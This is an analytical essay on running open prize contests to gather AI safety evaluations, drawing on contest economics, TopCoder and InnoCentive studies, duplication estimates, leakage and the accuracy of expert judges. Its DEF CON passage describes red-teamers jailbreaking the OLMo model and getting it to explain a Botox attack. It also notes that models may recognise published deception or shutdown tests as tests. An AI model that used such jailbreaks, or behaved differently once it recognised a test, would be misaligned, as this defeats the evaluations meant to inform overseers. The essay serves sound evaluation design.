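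Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, explains why a sponsor would buy research through a contest. The sponsor cannot observe how hard researchers work, and a court cannot verify how good their results are, so an ordinary contract is hard to enforce. A prize fixed in advance avoids both problems. But in Taylor's model each researcher works less as the number of contestants grows, so the sponsor does better by limiting entry. In the model in Fullerton and McAfee's *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (1999), the ideal number of contestants is two, and the sponsor can choose them by auctioning places.

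A simple version of such a model shows why. Let each contestant's chance of winning equal their share of everyone's total effort, and let V be the prize. A contestant who weighs the cost of effort against the chance of winning will, in equilibrium, spend

V·(n − 1)/n².

With a single prize of $500,000, two contestants each put in $125,000 of work, ten each put in $45,000, and 600 each put in about $832. Total effort rises with the number of contestants, from $250,000 to almost $500,000, so the argument for having only two depends on the fixed cost of taking part. If every entrant spends $2,000 on learning the rules and setting up software, 600 entrants spend $1.2 million before anyone has improved an entry.

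The same model predicts how many people will enter. Each entrant's expected profit before fixed costs is V/n², so with a fixed cost of $2,000 only 15 people should enter. The fixed cost would have to be under $1.40 for 600 to enter. But large contests exist, so many entrants must want something besides the expected prize money, overestimate their chances, or submit work they would have done anyway. A sponsor cannot assume that such people respond to prizes as the model predicts.

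Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, brought the effort problem and parallel search into one model. Their argument is that a larger field also gives the sponsor a more varied set of solutions, which can outweigh the loss of effort. A stripped-down version makes the condition visible. Let an entry's quality be r·ln(effort) plus luck, where r measures how much effort pays, and let luck follow a thin-tailed distribution (the Gumbel) with scale μ. The luckiest of n entries then improves by μ·ln n. Since effort per entrant falls roughly as 1/n, quality drops by r·ln n. The best entry therefore changes by about

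(μ − r)·ln n,

and open entry wins if μ is greater than r, that is, if the result depends more on hitting on the right approach than on hours of work. When r is greater, a large field cannot even last in this model, because contestants would expect to lose money and leave.

Highly expert contestants may work harder as the field grows, because a larger field raises the performance they have to beat. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* makes this point in correcting Terwiesch and Xu's theory, which had wrongly implied that every contestant works less. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found this pattern in software contests, where most participants did worse with more competitors but the most skilled did better. A sponsor who needs one excellent evaluation can accept less effort from most entrants if the best ones are trying harder.

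*Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) found that stiffer competition in logo design contests led designers to produce original designs instead of adjusting their earlier ones. But when competition was heavy, they stopped putting in effort altogether.

### Evidence from software contests

The most direct test of the trade-off comes from TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write algorithms. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses TopCoder's records from 2001 to 2007. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their solutions. TopCoder divided the hundreds of people in each event into virtual rooms of up to 20, each with its own ranking and prizes. The data cover 645 problems and contain 9,661 observations, where an observation is one room's results on one problem.

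Rooms differed in size mainly because some entrants didn't show up and because the number of entrants rarely divided evenly. Contestants didn't know the problems or their rivals when they decided whether to come. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem at the same time, adjusting for contestants' skill ratings, which is nearly as good as running an experiment.

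Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by 4.63 points, from a mean of 283, so going from 15 to 20 people lowered the average by about 23 points, or 8%. Per added competitor, the 90th-percentile score fell by 9.39 points and the median by 1.68. The winning score fell by only 0.88 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, because having more people try made up for most of the lost effort.

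The result depended strongly on the problem. About half the problems belonged to one field, such as geometry or sorting, and could be solved with a standard method. The rest combined several fields. In one single-field problem, contestants had to work out how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it, and one contestant wrote that almost everybody had solved it differently.

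| Effect of one more competitor | Single-field problems | Multi-field problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −8.07 | −2.32 |
| Winning score | −5.46 | +2.19 |

This fits the theory that having more competitors helps when the right approach is uncertain. There is good evidence that extra competitors lower the winning score less on multi-field problems than on others, since the difference is 7.65 points with a standard error of 3.10. The evidence that they raise the winning score on multi-field problems is much weaker, because the estimated gain of 2.19 points is smaller than that standard error.

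A sponsor also can't use the figures to predict what 600 entrants would do. Nearly all rooms had 15 to 20 people, and because the time was fixed, contestants could vary only how hard they concentrated. Entrants to a three-month contest can also work fewer hours or never finish. TopCoder kept rooms small partly because it feared that large ones would discourage people.

The drop in average scores carries over well to sprints with small prizes, because it was just as large in contests without cash, at 5.74 points for each added competitor. Programmers also cared about winning itself and about their public ratings, which employers such as Google and Facebook consulted, and more rivals made those rewards harder to earn too.

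An evaluation contest may resemble either kind of problem. Designing a test of whether a model conceals its abilities draws on machine learning, psychology and measurement, and nobody has a standard method. Writing another hacking challenge in an established format is more like the card bridge problem. On this evidence, a sponsor should let everyone compete to design the concealment test, but ask a few competent people to write the hacking challenge.

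### How to divide the prizes

A single large prize gives the strongest reason to aim for first place, but it gives no incentive to people who doubt they can win it. If 600 people compete for ten prizes of $50,000 each, 590 of them will receive nothing, and an average entrant has a 1.7% chance of a prize. An entrant with five times that chance can expect about $4,200 on average, enough for a week's work at $100 an hour.

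Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, showed that the best way to divide the prize money depends on how luck is distributed. When the distribution has a thin tail, a single prize produces the most total effort. When it has a heavy tail, the sponsor should split the money among several prizes, because extreme luck will often decide first place and extra work does little to change that. The conditions that favour a mass contest, where a few entries are worth far more than the rest, may therefore also favour many prizes. But a sponsor who cares only about the quality of the best entry, rather than total effort, may still prefer a large first prize.

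*Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments* (Freeman and Gelber, 2010) reports an experiment in which people solved the fewest mazes when their pay did not depend on performance, more when there was one large prize, and the most when there were several prizes of different sizes. The effect was strongest when participants knew how many mazes they and the others had solved in an earlier round, which fits the idea that weaker contestants stop trying when there is only one prize. But solving mazes is routine work, and the experiment measured output by quantity. In Kireyev's simulations of idea contests, the number of prizes hardly mattered when there were many contestants.

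Another remedy is to split contestants into small groups, as TopCoder did. Its contestants competed in groups of 20, which raised each person's chance of winning while still producing hundreds of attempts at every problem. An evaluation contest could do the same by awarding prizes within randomly assigned groups and then letting the group winners compete for a larger prize. The drawback is that two outstanding entries may land in the same group.

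### How often entrants repeat each other

People who work separately cannot avoid duplicating some of each other's ideas. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms duplicate too much because too many of them enter. How much effort is wasted depends on how many distinct ideas there are to find.

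Suppose N ideas are equally likely to occur to an entrant. One entry misses a given idea with probability 1 − 1/N, and n entries all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. The expected number of distinct ideas is therefore

N·(1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ).

If there are 200 possible ideas, 100 entries cover about 79 of them and 600 entries cover about 190, so six times as many entries yield 2.4 times as many ideas. The chance that the next entry contains a new idea falls from 61% after 100 entries to 5% after 600.

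Repeated ideas also lower the expected quality of the best entry. If an entry's quality depended only on its idea, 600 entries would be equivalent to about 190 independent draws, and under a normal distribution the expected best would be 2.7 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.1. In practice the loss is smaller, because people carry out the same idea with different skill and the sponsor can keep the best version.

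Kornish and Ulrich estimated N from how often ideas were repeated. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, releasing them and seeing how often they catch the same fish again. Frequent recaptures suggest a small population. Kornish and Ulrich applied this reasoning to five collections of 232 to 311 ideas. The ideas came from students of innovation, who each contributed about five.

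To decide which ideas were the same, the researchers asked 230 raters to read lists of about 80 ideas and group the ones that were similar and the ones that were essentially identical. They treated two ideas as identical if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had grouped them as identical. They then counted the distinct ideas, u, among the n in each collection, and solved u = N·(1 − e^(−n/N)) for N. This equation closely approximates the formula above.

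| Collection | Ideas | Distinct ideas | Estimated total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 220 | 2,165 (1,205–3,704) |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 2,735 (1,493–4,762) |
| New products I | 290 | 271 | 2,115 (1,333–3,333) |
| New products II | 286 | 267 | 2,056 (1,299–3,226) |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 271 | 1,103 (806–1,493) |

Few ideas were strict repeats, even on the narrow topic of classroom technology. If about 2,000 evaluation ideas are available, 600 entries should contain about 518 distinct ones, so a sponsor need not worry much about duplicates.

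But the answer depends on what counts as the same idea. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped ideas into broader categories, such as products for travel. They found 62 of an estimated 69 categories in the classroom collection, and 88 of an estimated 103 in the first set of new products. About 300 ideas therefore covered nearly every category, while most of the specific ideas remained undiscovered. A safety sponsor will often care about the broader categories. Two tests in which a model can lie about its work are different ideas, but a developer may learn little from the second after running the first.

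Some ideas are also more likely to occur to people than others. Suppose that 20 of the 200 ideas are popular and attract 80% of entries, while the other 180 share the rest. Then 100 entries cover about 39 ideas, instead of the 79 they would cover if all ideas were equally likely, and 600 entries cover about 108 instead of 190. Most of the later entries repeat popular ideas that earlier entries already covered.

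Unequal popularity also makes the estimate too low. Suppose 200 ideas exist, some more popular than others, and an organiser sees 39 distinct ones among 100 entries. If the organiser assumed that all ideas were equally likely, they would estimate that only about 43 existed. This bias was slight in the student collections, where Kornish and Ulrich's estimates rose by 4% to 10% when they replaced the assumption of equal popularity with the frequencies they had observed. Evaluation ideas may be more concentrated than student product ideas, though, because entrants to a safety contest tend to have read the same well-known papers.

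Organisers could easily use this method during a contest. If 95 of the first 100 entries are distinct, the estimated total is about 970 ideas, and more advertising will bring in new ones. If only 65 are distinct, the estimate is about 107, and the organisers should change the brief or approach different people. Both estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Shared information and shared assistants

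Entrants repeat each other more when they draw on the same information. Some contests publish entries as they arrive, which lets people build on good work but also leads them to take similar approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *Open Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, ran a field experiment on TopCoder using a computational biology problem. Some contestants could see and reuse others' solutions during the contest, while others could see them only at the end. Early disclosure reduced participation and effort, and contestants converged on fewer technical approaches. But their solutions performed better because contestants could improve on the best work so far.

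Disclosure therefore helps when scores reliably show which approach is ahead, as they did in that experiment. If early judges of an evaluation contest favour a polished but invalid test, disclosure leads other entrants to copy its faults.

Past success can also narrow the range of ideas a person proposes. Bayus (2013), in *Crowdsourcing New Product Ideas over Time*, studied IdeaStorm, a site where Dell collected suggestions from customers. Contributors whose ideas had been implemented tended to propose similar ones afterwards and were less likely to succeed again. The effect was weaker among those who commented on a wide variety of other people's ideas. Contest organisers who keep inviting past winners may get evaluations similar to those they already have.

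Reading others' ideas can make people more productive. *Crowding-Out or Crowding-In?* shows this with 185,681 suggestions from a large manufacturer. Employees who evaluated colleagues' suggestions were about three times as likely to submit one of their own that day as on the day before, and the effect lasted roughly two weeks. The new suggestions resembled those they had just evaluated, mostly by offering a different solution to the same problem. They were 19% more valuable than the same employees' other ideas but no more novel. Showing contest entrants a list of unsolved measurement problems might help similarly, with less risk of their copying each other's solutions.

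Entrants who never see each other's work may still receive the same suggestion from the same AI model. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but the assisted stories were also more similar to each other than the unassisted ones.

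The same thing happens with product ideas. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, reanalysed experiments in which some people used ChatGPT to think of ideas. When asked to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, several participants working separately came up with the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

The effect on a contest could be large. If half the entrants in the earlier example, with 600 entries and 200 equally likely ideas, took their idea from an assistant that only ever suggests the same 20, the entries would cover about 160 ideas, compared with 190 if nobody had used it. The 300 people who think for themselves would cover about 156, and the 300 who use the assistant would add about four more.

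The narrowing depends partly on how people use the models. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) compared GPT-4's ideas for products aimed at college students with students' own ideas. With ordinary prompts, the model's ideas were less varied. When it was asked to list ideas first and then make them bolder and more different, their variety came close to that of the students' ideas. All these experiments used older models, and stories and toys are easier to invent than valid tests, so the size of the effect in a current evaluation contest is unknown.

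Organisers could measure how much AI assistants reduce the variety of ideas. They could ask entrants to submit a short description of their idea before they start building, and to say whether an assistant suggested it. They could then compare the number of distinct ideas in equal samples of assisted and unassisted entries. Entrants could still use AI freely to write code afterwards, when it matters much less that everyone has the same help.

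## Who enters and what they can build in public

People who have read the same papers tend to propose the same tests, so one entrant with unusual training may add more to a contest than fifty with the usual training. The case for letting anyone enter rests largely on studies in which outsiders solved problems that specialists had failed to solve. But outsiders have to do more in an evaluation contest than they did in those studies, and some of the tests that sponsors want most are unsafe to build in public.

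### Outsiders who beat the specialists

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to research problems. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. Any of the site's members, who numbered up to 80,000, could compete. The average prize was about $30,000. On average, about 240 people read the full description of a problem and ten submitted solutions. The firms accepted solutions to 49 of the problems, or 29.5%.

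Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point raised the chance of winning by about 3.3 percentage points, after adjustment for hours worked and for who chose to compete. The standard error was 1.7 points, so the true effect could be close to zero, and the evidence was weaker still when the researchers excluded team entries.

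They attribute this to outsiders bringing methods that the problem's own field doesn't use. In one case, a physicist applied electromagnetism to what a firm had considered a chemistry problem. Nearly three quarters of the winners had built at least partly on existing solutions, their own or other people's. Any one outsider is unlikely to have a method that fits, which is why the firms needed to reach so many people.

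In the same model, women who submitted solutions were also 23.4 percentage points more likely to win than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to women's exclusion from the core of the scientific establishment, which would make them outsiders of another kind. But only seven of the winners in the survey were women. Among all 993 people who submitted solutions, 9 of 113 women (8%) and 50 of 880 men (6%) won, a difference that chance could easily produce.

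These outsiders were highly trained. Among survey respondents, 65% had doctorates and another 19% had other advanced degrees. Winners had worked for an average of 112 hours. The choice of problems also favoured outsiders. If a firm's chemists have already tried the methods chemists know, any remaining solution is more likely to come from another field. A sponsor whose problem no specialist has attempted cannot count on outsiders having this advantage.

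Customers can be useful outsiders too. *The Value of Crowdsourcing* (Poetz and Schreier, 2012) compared ideas for baby products from a company's professionals with ideas that users entered in a contest. Executives rated the ideas without knowing who had proposed them. The users' ideas scored higher on novelty and customer benefit and somewhat lower on feasibility. According to a summary with the same title (Moulvi, 2013), 16 of the 22 ideas rated highly novel came from users. An article by the Rotterdam School of Management also reports that the bestselling furniture at the Japanese retailer Muji often came from crowdsourced designs.

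Lower feasibility did little harm in the baby-products contest, because most ideas were feasible. It could matter a great deal in an evaluation contest, because anyone can suggest testing whether a model would sabotage its owner's work, but few people can build a test that measures this. The baby-products result is a good reason to ask people who use AI models every day which behaviours need testing, but a weaker reason to expect finished evaluations from them.

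The most impressive numbers come from another TopCoder contest, described in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013). Cells assemble antibody genes from shorter segments, with random changes at the joins, and immunologists want to know which segments went into each gene. The researchers removed the biology and presented the task as a text puzzle. Contestants received 100,000 strings of letters, each combining one entry from each of three known lists, with some letters altered. Their programs had to identify the three entries.

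In a two-week contest with $6,000 in prizes, 122 people submitted 654 programs. None of them was a computational biologist. MegaBLAST, which academics use widely, identified 72% of the segments correctly, and a program by one of the researchers identified 77%. Thirty contestants beat MegaBLAST, and sixteen beat both programs. Eight reached 80%, close to the maximum possible. On a million sequences, the three fastest entries took 16 seconds, compared with 47 minutes for the researcher's program and more than four hours for MegaBLAST.

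In *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions*, Blasco, Endres and colleagues (2019) report three more successes of this kind, each with 33 to 85 participants. The winner of one contest cut the computing needed to group antibody sequences by a factor of 108,800, though translating the original program into a faster language would alone have cut it by a factor of about ten.

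### Solving a test and writing one

In the TopCoder contests, specialists wrote the problem and the scoring rule and outsiders supplied the answers, whereas an evaluation contest asks outsiders to write the problem and scoring rule themselves. Lakhani and colleagues had to build separate datasets for practice, live feedback and final scoring, and they warned that contestants would find and exploit any accidental pattern in the data. *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development* describes a genetics contest whose organisers also gave entrants a working program to improve and required results within 0.1% of that program's.

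These contests therefore show that outsiders are good at beating a test, but provide little evidence about whether they can write one. Blasco and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an agreed measure of how good a solution is, which many problems lack. The evidence applies best to contests in which the sponsor sets the measure. For example, a sponsor could give everyone the same hacking test and pay whoever gets the highest score from a given model. That would show whether earlier testers had underestimated the model, and the sponsor could check every entry by running it.

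A closer comparison is a two-day bounty at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, described in *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024). The 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A flaw meant behaviour that contradicted the model's published documentation, so each report had to make a small scientific argument. Participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

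The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common fault was showing a known kind of failure once, usually with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), instead of showing that the model failed systematically. For instance, the documentation stated that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups, and a single failure is consistent with that claim. A model that refuses exactly 95% will fail on one question in 20 on average, and on four or more out of 20 only about 1.6% of the time. Four failures out of 20 would be good evidence of a flaw, but only if the tester had chosen the questions before seeing how the model answered them.

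Some participants quickly learned to go beyond single jailbreaks. One security engineer started with them, argued with the judges about why they weren't enough, and ended up earning $2,350, mostly for systematic demonstrations. The organisers had kept him going by adding a $50 reward for interesting single prompts, but it drew so many jailbreaks that they stopped paying it for jailbreaks after the first day. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without the judges' face-to-face help. An online contest with thousands of entrants would need a substitute, such as a template and published examples of accepted reports.

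The best single submission required no hacking and came from a researcher at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The researcher asked OLMo for help with laws that did not exist, such as an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, and the model described them. The researcher had eight such prompts, and the judges asked for 20. The finished report led the Allen Institute to add a warning about professional advice to the documentation. The researcher still concluded that safety evaluations need subject-matter experts, because judging legal advice about real laws takes lawyers.

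### Knowledge, models and computing

Anyone can check whether a bill exists, but few people can tell whether a model's advice about a virus is correct or would remove a real obstacle for an attacker. Lakhani and colleagues could take the biology out of their problem because the solution didn't depend on it, but a test of dangerous biological knowledge can't remove the biology because that is what it measures.

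A general call is also an inefficient way to find rare experts. About 4% of the people who read a full problem description on InnoCentive went on to submit a solution. At that rate, getting ten entries from virologists would require 250 virologists to read the description. If one in 2,000 members of a general contest platform is a virologist, half a million members would have to read it. Writing directly to virology departments would take much less effort.

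Entrants also lack access to unreleased models, which matter most because developers want to know about dangerous capabilities before release. They can try out a test only on released models, so they must guess how hard to make it. A developer could help by running promising entries on an unreleased model and telling organisers which ones still leave room for higher scores, without giving entrants access.

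Even with a released model, outsiders may not know what they are testing. At DEF CON, a second model checked requests to OLMo for harmful content. The organisers later discovered that when a request was flagged, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and many reports reflected this part of the set-up, which participants could not see.

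Computing costs limit entrants too. The blogger zxsimon describes a winning entry to Google DeepMind and Kaggle's 2026 contest in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. The entry tests planning and flexibility with simple games. In one, the model chooses between gathering resources now and building a farm to produce them later, and the goal changes partway through. A full run covers eight variants with 100 scenarios each, and a game can last more than 20 turns.

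The model rereads the whole game so far on every turn. If each turn adds k tokens (the word fragments that models process), the model reads k·T(T + 1)/2 tokens over a game of T turns. With 500 tokens a turn and 20 turns, that is 105,000 tokens a game, or 84 million for all 800 games. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, one run on one model costs about $250, excluding the model's output, and a designer has to repeat the run after every change. zxsimon shortened the prompts and ended games early once the result was clear, and Kaggle increased the entry's computing allowance. Without a larger allowance, a contest favours people whose employers pay for computing.

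The same account contains a good example of an outsider's borrowing. Economists often trust what people buy more than what they say they want. zxsimon proposed measuring a model's confidence in the same way, by having it bet on its answers. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3, and declining to answer costs nothing. A model that maximises its expected winnings should answer only if its chance p of being right satisfies

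p > 3(1 − p),

which means p must exceed 75%. This test needs no secret knowledge or special access, although it assumes that the model bets rationally. The winning games have a different weakness, which zxsimon admits: nobody has shown that success at them predicts success at real work.

### Hazardous tests and leaked tests

Publishing a dangerous-capability evaluation can cause harm directly. To score answers about making a weapon, the tester needs an answer key, which may be more useful to an attacker than the model is. Reports of successful attacks on a model carry a similar risk. The CSET researcher earned their first DEF CON bounty by getting OLMo to explain a terrorist attack with Botox, and had to write down how to do it to claim the money.

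Leakage damages the test itself, and it affects harmless tests as much as hazardous ones. METR asked contributors to its bounty to keep their work off the public web and to keep files on services such as Google Drive fully private, because a link that anyone could open was not safe enough. It also asked them to turn off chat history when using ChatGPT and to avoid other AI assistants unless they could be sure the provider would not train on their data. Entrants who let an assistant write their code may leak a test without publishing anything.

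Staff of Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests, argue for an even stricter standard in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025). They say evaluators should treat a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over the internet. Every major language model they had tried showed detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test sets. The Kaggle staff accept that other researchers cannot rerun a test they have never seen, but would give up some reproducibility for trustworthy results.

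The rule is a precaution. Providers do not necessarily train on every question they receive, and many let customers prevent storage, but outsiders cannot check what a provider does with their questions. Applied strictly, the rule would also disqualify most entries to Kaggle's own contest with Google DeepMind, because Burnell and Kelly invited entrants to develop their tests by running them on a range of frontier models. Those tests would count as leaked before any judge saw them.

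Having many entrants is a bigger problem when tasks contain dangerous information than when they only need to stay private to remain useful as tests. Suppose 100 people each write one task, and each has a 1% chance of letting it leak. On average, one task leaks and the other 99 remain usable. But if every task contains information that could help someone cause mass casualties, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one leaks, which is 63%. The chance is the same if the sponsor gives all 100 entrants a single secret brief. Open entry can therefore produce a mostly private collection of harmless tests, but it is a poor way to handle information that could do serious harm if it leaked even once.

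### How contests can protect their tests

Sculley and colleagues believe contests are well placed to prevent leakage, because organisers have years of practice in stopping cheating. In a typical Kaggle contest, entrants submit models, and the organisers can run them offline on data that no entrant has seen. An evaluation contest cannot copy this directly, since the entrants write the tests, but it can adapt some of the methods.

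Private submission keeps tests off the public web, where companies collect much of their training data. InnoCentive also protected sponsors by showing members only a summary of each problem until they accepted a confidentiality agreement. Under these agreements, 14,659 people read at least one full description. Such an agreement may be enough for a commercial secret, because a company can sue for its losses, but it is not enough for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, because a lawsuit cannot undo the disclosure. Secrecy also takes away some of an entrant's reward, since losing teams may want to publish their work.

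Delayed release gives entrants that credit later and lets other researchers check the scoring. LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly adds questions from recent sources, holds back its newest questions and can publish older sets. Organisers can also publish part of a test immediately, as the FACTS Grounding benchmark does with half its items. Testers can then compare a model's scores on the two halves, and a much higher score on the public half suggests that the model has seen it before. Neither approach makes hazardous material safe to publish, because a dangerous method usually remains dangerous after the test is obsolete.

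Contests can deal with leakage by running new rounds with new test items. The Konwinski Prize, a Kaggle contest for models that fix software bugs, freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on bugs that people have reported in the meantime. A sponsor of evaluations could ask entrants for a program that generates new items, then use one batch for development and another for the real test. This would work for zxsimon's farm game, where the numbers and the change of goal can vary, but not for a list of expert questions, which specialists would have to rewrite each time. New rounds can also restore headroom, but testers must rerun older models on the new items to distinguish progress from a change in difficulty.

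Organisers can reduce the hazard itself by asking for harmless stand-ins, as METR did when it told contributors to test the underlying skill in a safe setting. For example, an entrant might test whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure that uses baker's yeast instead of a dangerous microbe. The sponsor has to establish that skill with yeast indicates skill with the microbe. A specialist could run both tests on several models, but stronger models will probably do better on both, so agreement between the scores is weak evidence of this. A more informative check is whether the two tests rank models of similar general ability in the same order. Stand-ins can leak like any other test, so they also need private submission or fresh rounds.

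### Which evaluations suit open entry

An evaluation suits open entry when many people have the necessary knowledge, the sponsor can check the result, and publication would do little harm. The table runs from the best fit to the worst.

| Evaluation | What an entrant needs | Main obstacle | Suitable call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable behaviour in a released model, such as inventing laws | Access to the model and patience | Single examples presented as evidence | Open bounty with worked examples |
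| Simple game with an exact score | Programming and a computing budget | Uncertain link to real work | Open contest with free computing and fresh versions |
| Hacking challenge on a deliberately flawed machine | Security skills | Leaked solutions | Open call with private submission |
| Test of deception or of resistance to shutdown | A convincing setting and skill in running AI agents | No simple check of validity | Open call for designs, then private development |
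| Dangerous biology or chemistry | Rare expertise | Hazardous answers | Open call for stand-ins only, with vetted specialists for the rest |
| Test that uses classified facts or a developer's internal systems | Security clearance or a job at the developer | Outsiders cannot build it | No open call |

Ranking by the seriousness of the danger would give a different order. Hacking can do great damage, but a challenge built around a planted flaw on an isolated machine gives attackers little they don't already have, and a hidden string makes success easy to check. A challenge that used an unpatched flaw in real software would rank near the bottom. Tests of deception contain little hazardous information, but they are harder to run openly, partly because later models may recognise a published scenario as a test.

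For evaluations of deception, the InnoCentive results suggest looking for people who know a neighbouring problem well. Fraud investigators know how people hide what they are doing, and exam designers know how to write questions that candidates cannot answer from memory. Neither group is likely to hear about a contest announced only to AI researchers and hackers. A sponsor could ask them for two-page designs and pair the best entrants with engineers who build the tests in private.

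## How well expert judges pick the best entries

A fraud investigator may submit the best design for a test of deception, but the sponsor gains nothing from it if the judges pass it over. The calculations so far mostly assume that judges always recognise the best entry. Real judges may have half an hour to assess a write-up they cannot fully check, and they often disagree with each other.

### Adding screening error to the model

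Suppose an entry's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow normal distributions. An entry that scores z standard deviations above the average then has an expected quality only ρz standard deviations above average, where ρ is the screening accuracy. The rest of the high score is luck. Since the top score among n entries lies about e(n) standard deviations above the average, the expected quality of the chosen entry is

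μ + ρσ·e(n).

With 1,000 entries and a ρ of 0.5, the chosen entry is 1.62 standard deviations above average. With ten entries and perfect judges, it is 1.54 above. The larger contest's sponsor therefore attracts and reads 990 more entries for almost no benefit. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the larger contest's winning margin over the average entry by a fifth. To get the same improvement by adding entries, the sponsor would need nearly 12,000 in total.

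The simplest way to raise ρ is to average the scores of several judges. If r is the correlation between two judges' scores, and they agree only because both perceive true quality, the accuracy of k judges together is

ρ = √(kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)).

When r is 0.25, one judge has an accuracy of 0.50, three judges together have 0.71, and nine together have 0.87. The next table applies these accuracies to a contest with 600 entries.

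| Judges per entry | Accuracy (ρ) | Quality of the top-scoring entry | Chance that the best entry scores in the top 10 | Chance that it scores in the top 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 25% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 2.2 | 52% | 88% |
| 9 | 0.87 | 2.7 | 81% | 99% |

With one judge per entry, the best of the 600 entries has only a one-in-four chance of winning one of ten prizes. It has a much better chance of reaching a shortlist of 60, so a sponsor with hurried judges should use the first reading to pick a shortlist rather than the winners.

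Judges have limited time, so a sponsor has to choose between having them read more entries and having them read each one more carefully. Suppose the judges can manage 300 readings in total.

| Entries read | Judges per entry | Quality of the top-scoring entry |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 6 | 1.84 |
| 20 | 15 | 1.70 |

With 300 readings, judges pick a better winner by reading 50 entries six times each than by reading 300 entries once each, and a better one still by working in rounds. If one judge reads each of 200 entries, and five more judges then read the 20 with the highest scores, the winner is about 2.1 standard deviations above average. Terwiesch and Ulrich's tournaments use the same logic.

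### Where the model fails

Judges can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose each judge on a panel has an accuracy of 0.5, but the correlation between two judges is 0.5 instead of 0.25 because they all like polished write-ups. Nine such judges together have an accuracy of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 when the correlation is 0.25. Adding more judges could not raise the accuracy above 0.71. Organisers therefore cannot conclude that judges are right because they agree closely.

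The model also fails when errors have heavier tails than quality. In a large contest, the highest score then tends to go to the entry with the largest error. For example, suppose judges rank entries perfectly, except that one entry in 200 has a fault they miss, such as fabricated results, that earns it a top score whatever its quality. The chance that such an entry wins is 5% with ten entries and 95% with 600. With 600 entries, the winner's expected quality is barely above that of an average entry. Expected quality peaks at about 40 entries and falls with each additional entry.

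Heavy-tailed quality makes the best entries easier to pick, because even a careless judge may notice an entry a hundred times as valuable as the others. But when judges see only descriptions of the evaluations, a great one may look much like a good one.

### What experts achieve in practice

The best measurements of panel consistency come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The two committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of these papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021.

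These figures sound better than they are, because both committees rejected most papers and would often have agreed by chance. In 2021, two committees assessed the same 882 papers, and each accepted a little under a quarter of them. Both accepted 99 papers, and they disagreed on 203, or 23% of the total. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

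The result also gives a rough estimate of ρ. If both committees' scores are normally distributed, the 2021 decisions imply a correlation of about 0.56 between them. If the committees are equally accurate and their scores are related only through true quality, this correlation equals ρ², so ρ is about 0.75. ρ would be lower if the committees also shared tastes unrelated to quality. Treating each committee as three independent reviewers gives a correlation of about 0.3 between individual reviewers, close to the 0.25 in the tables above.

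A contest is much more selective than a conference. Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis suggests that decisions would become more arbitrary if NeurIPS accepted a smaller share of papers. Under the same assumptions as before, if two panels with a correlation of 0.56 each chose ten winners from 600 entries, they would agree on only about two winners.

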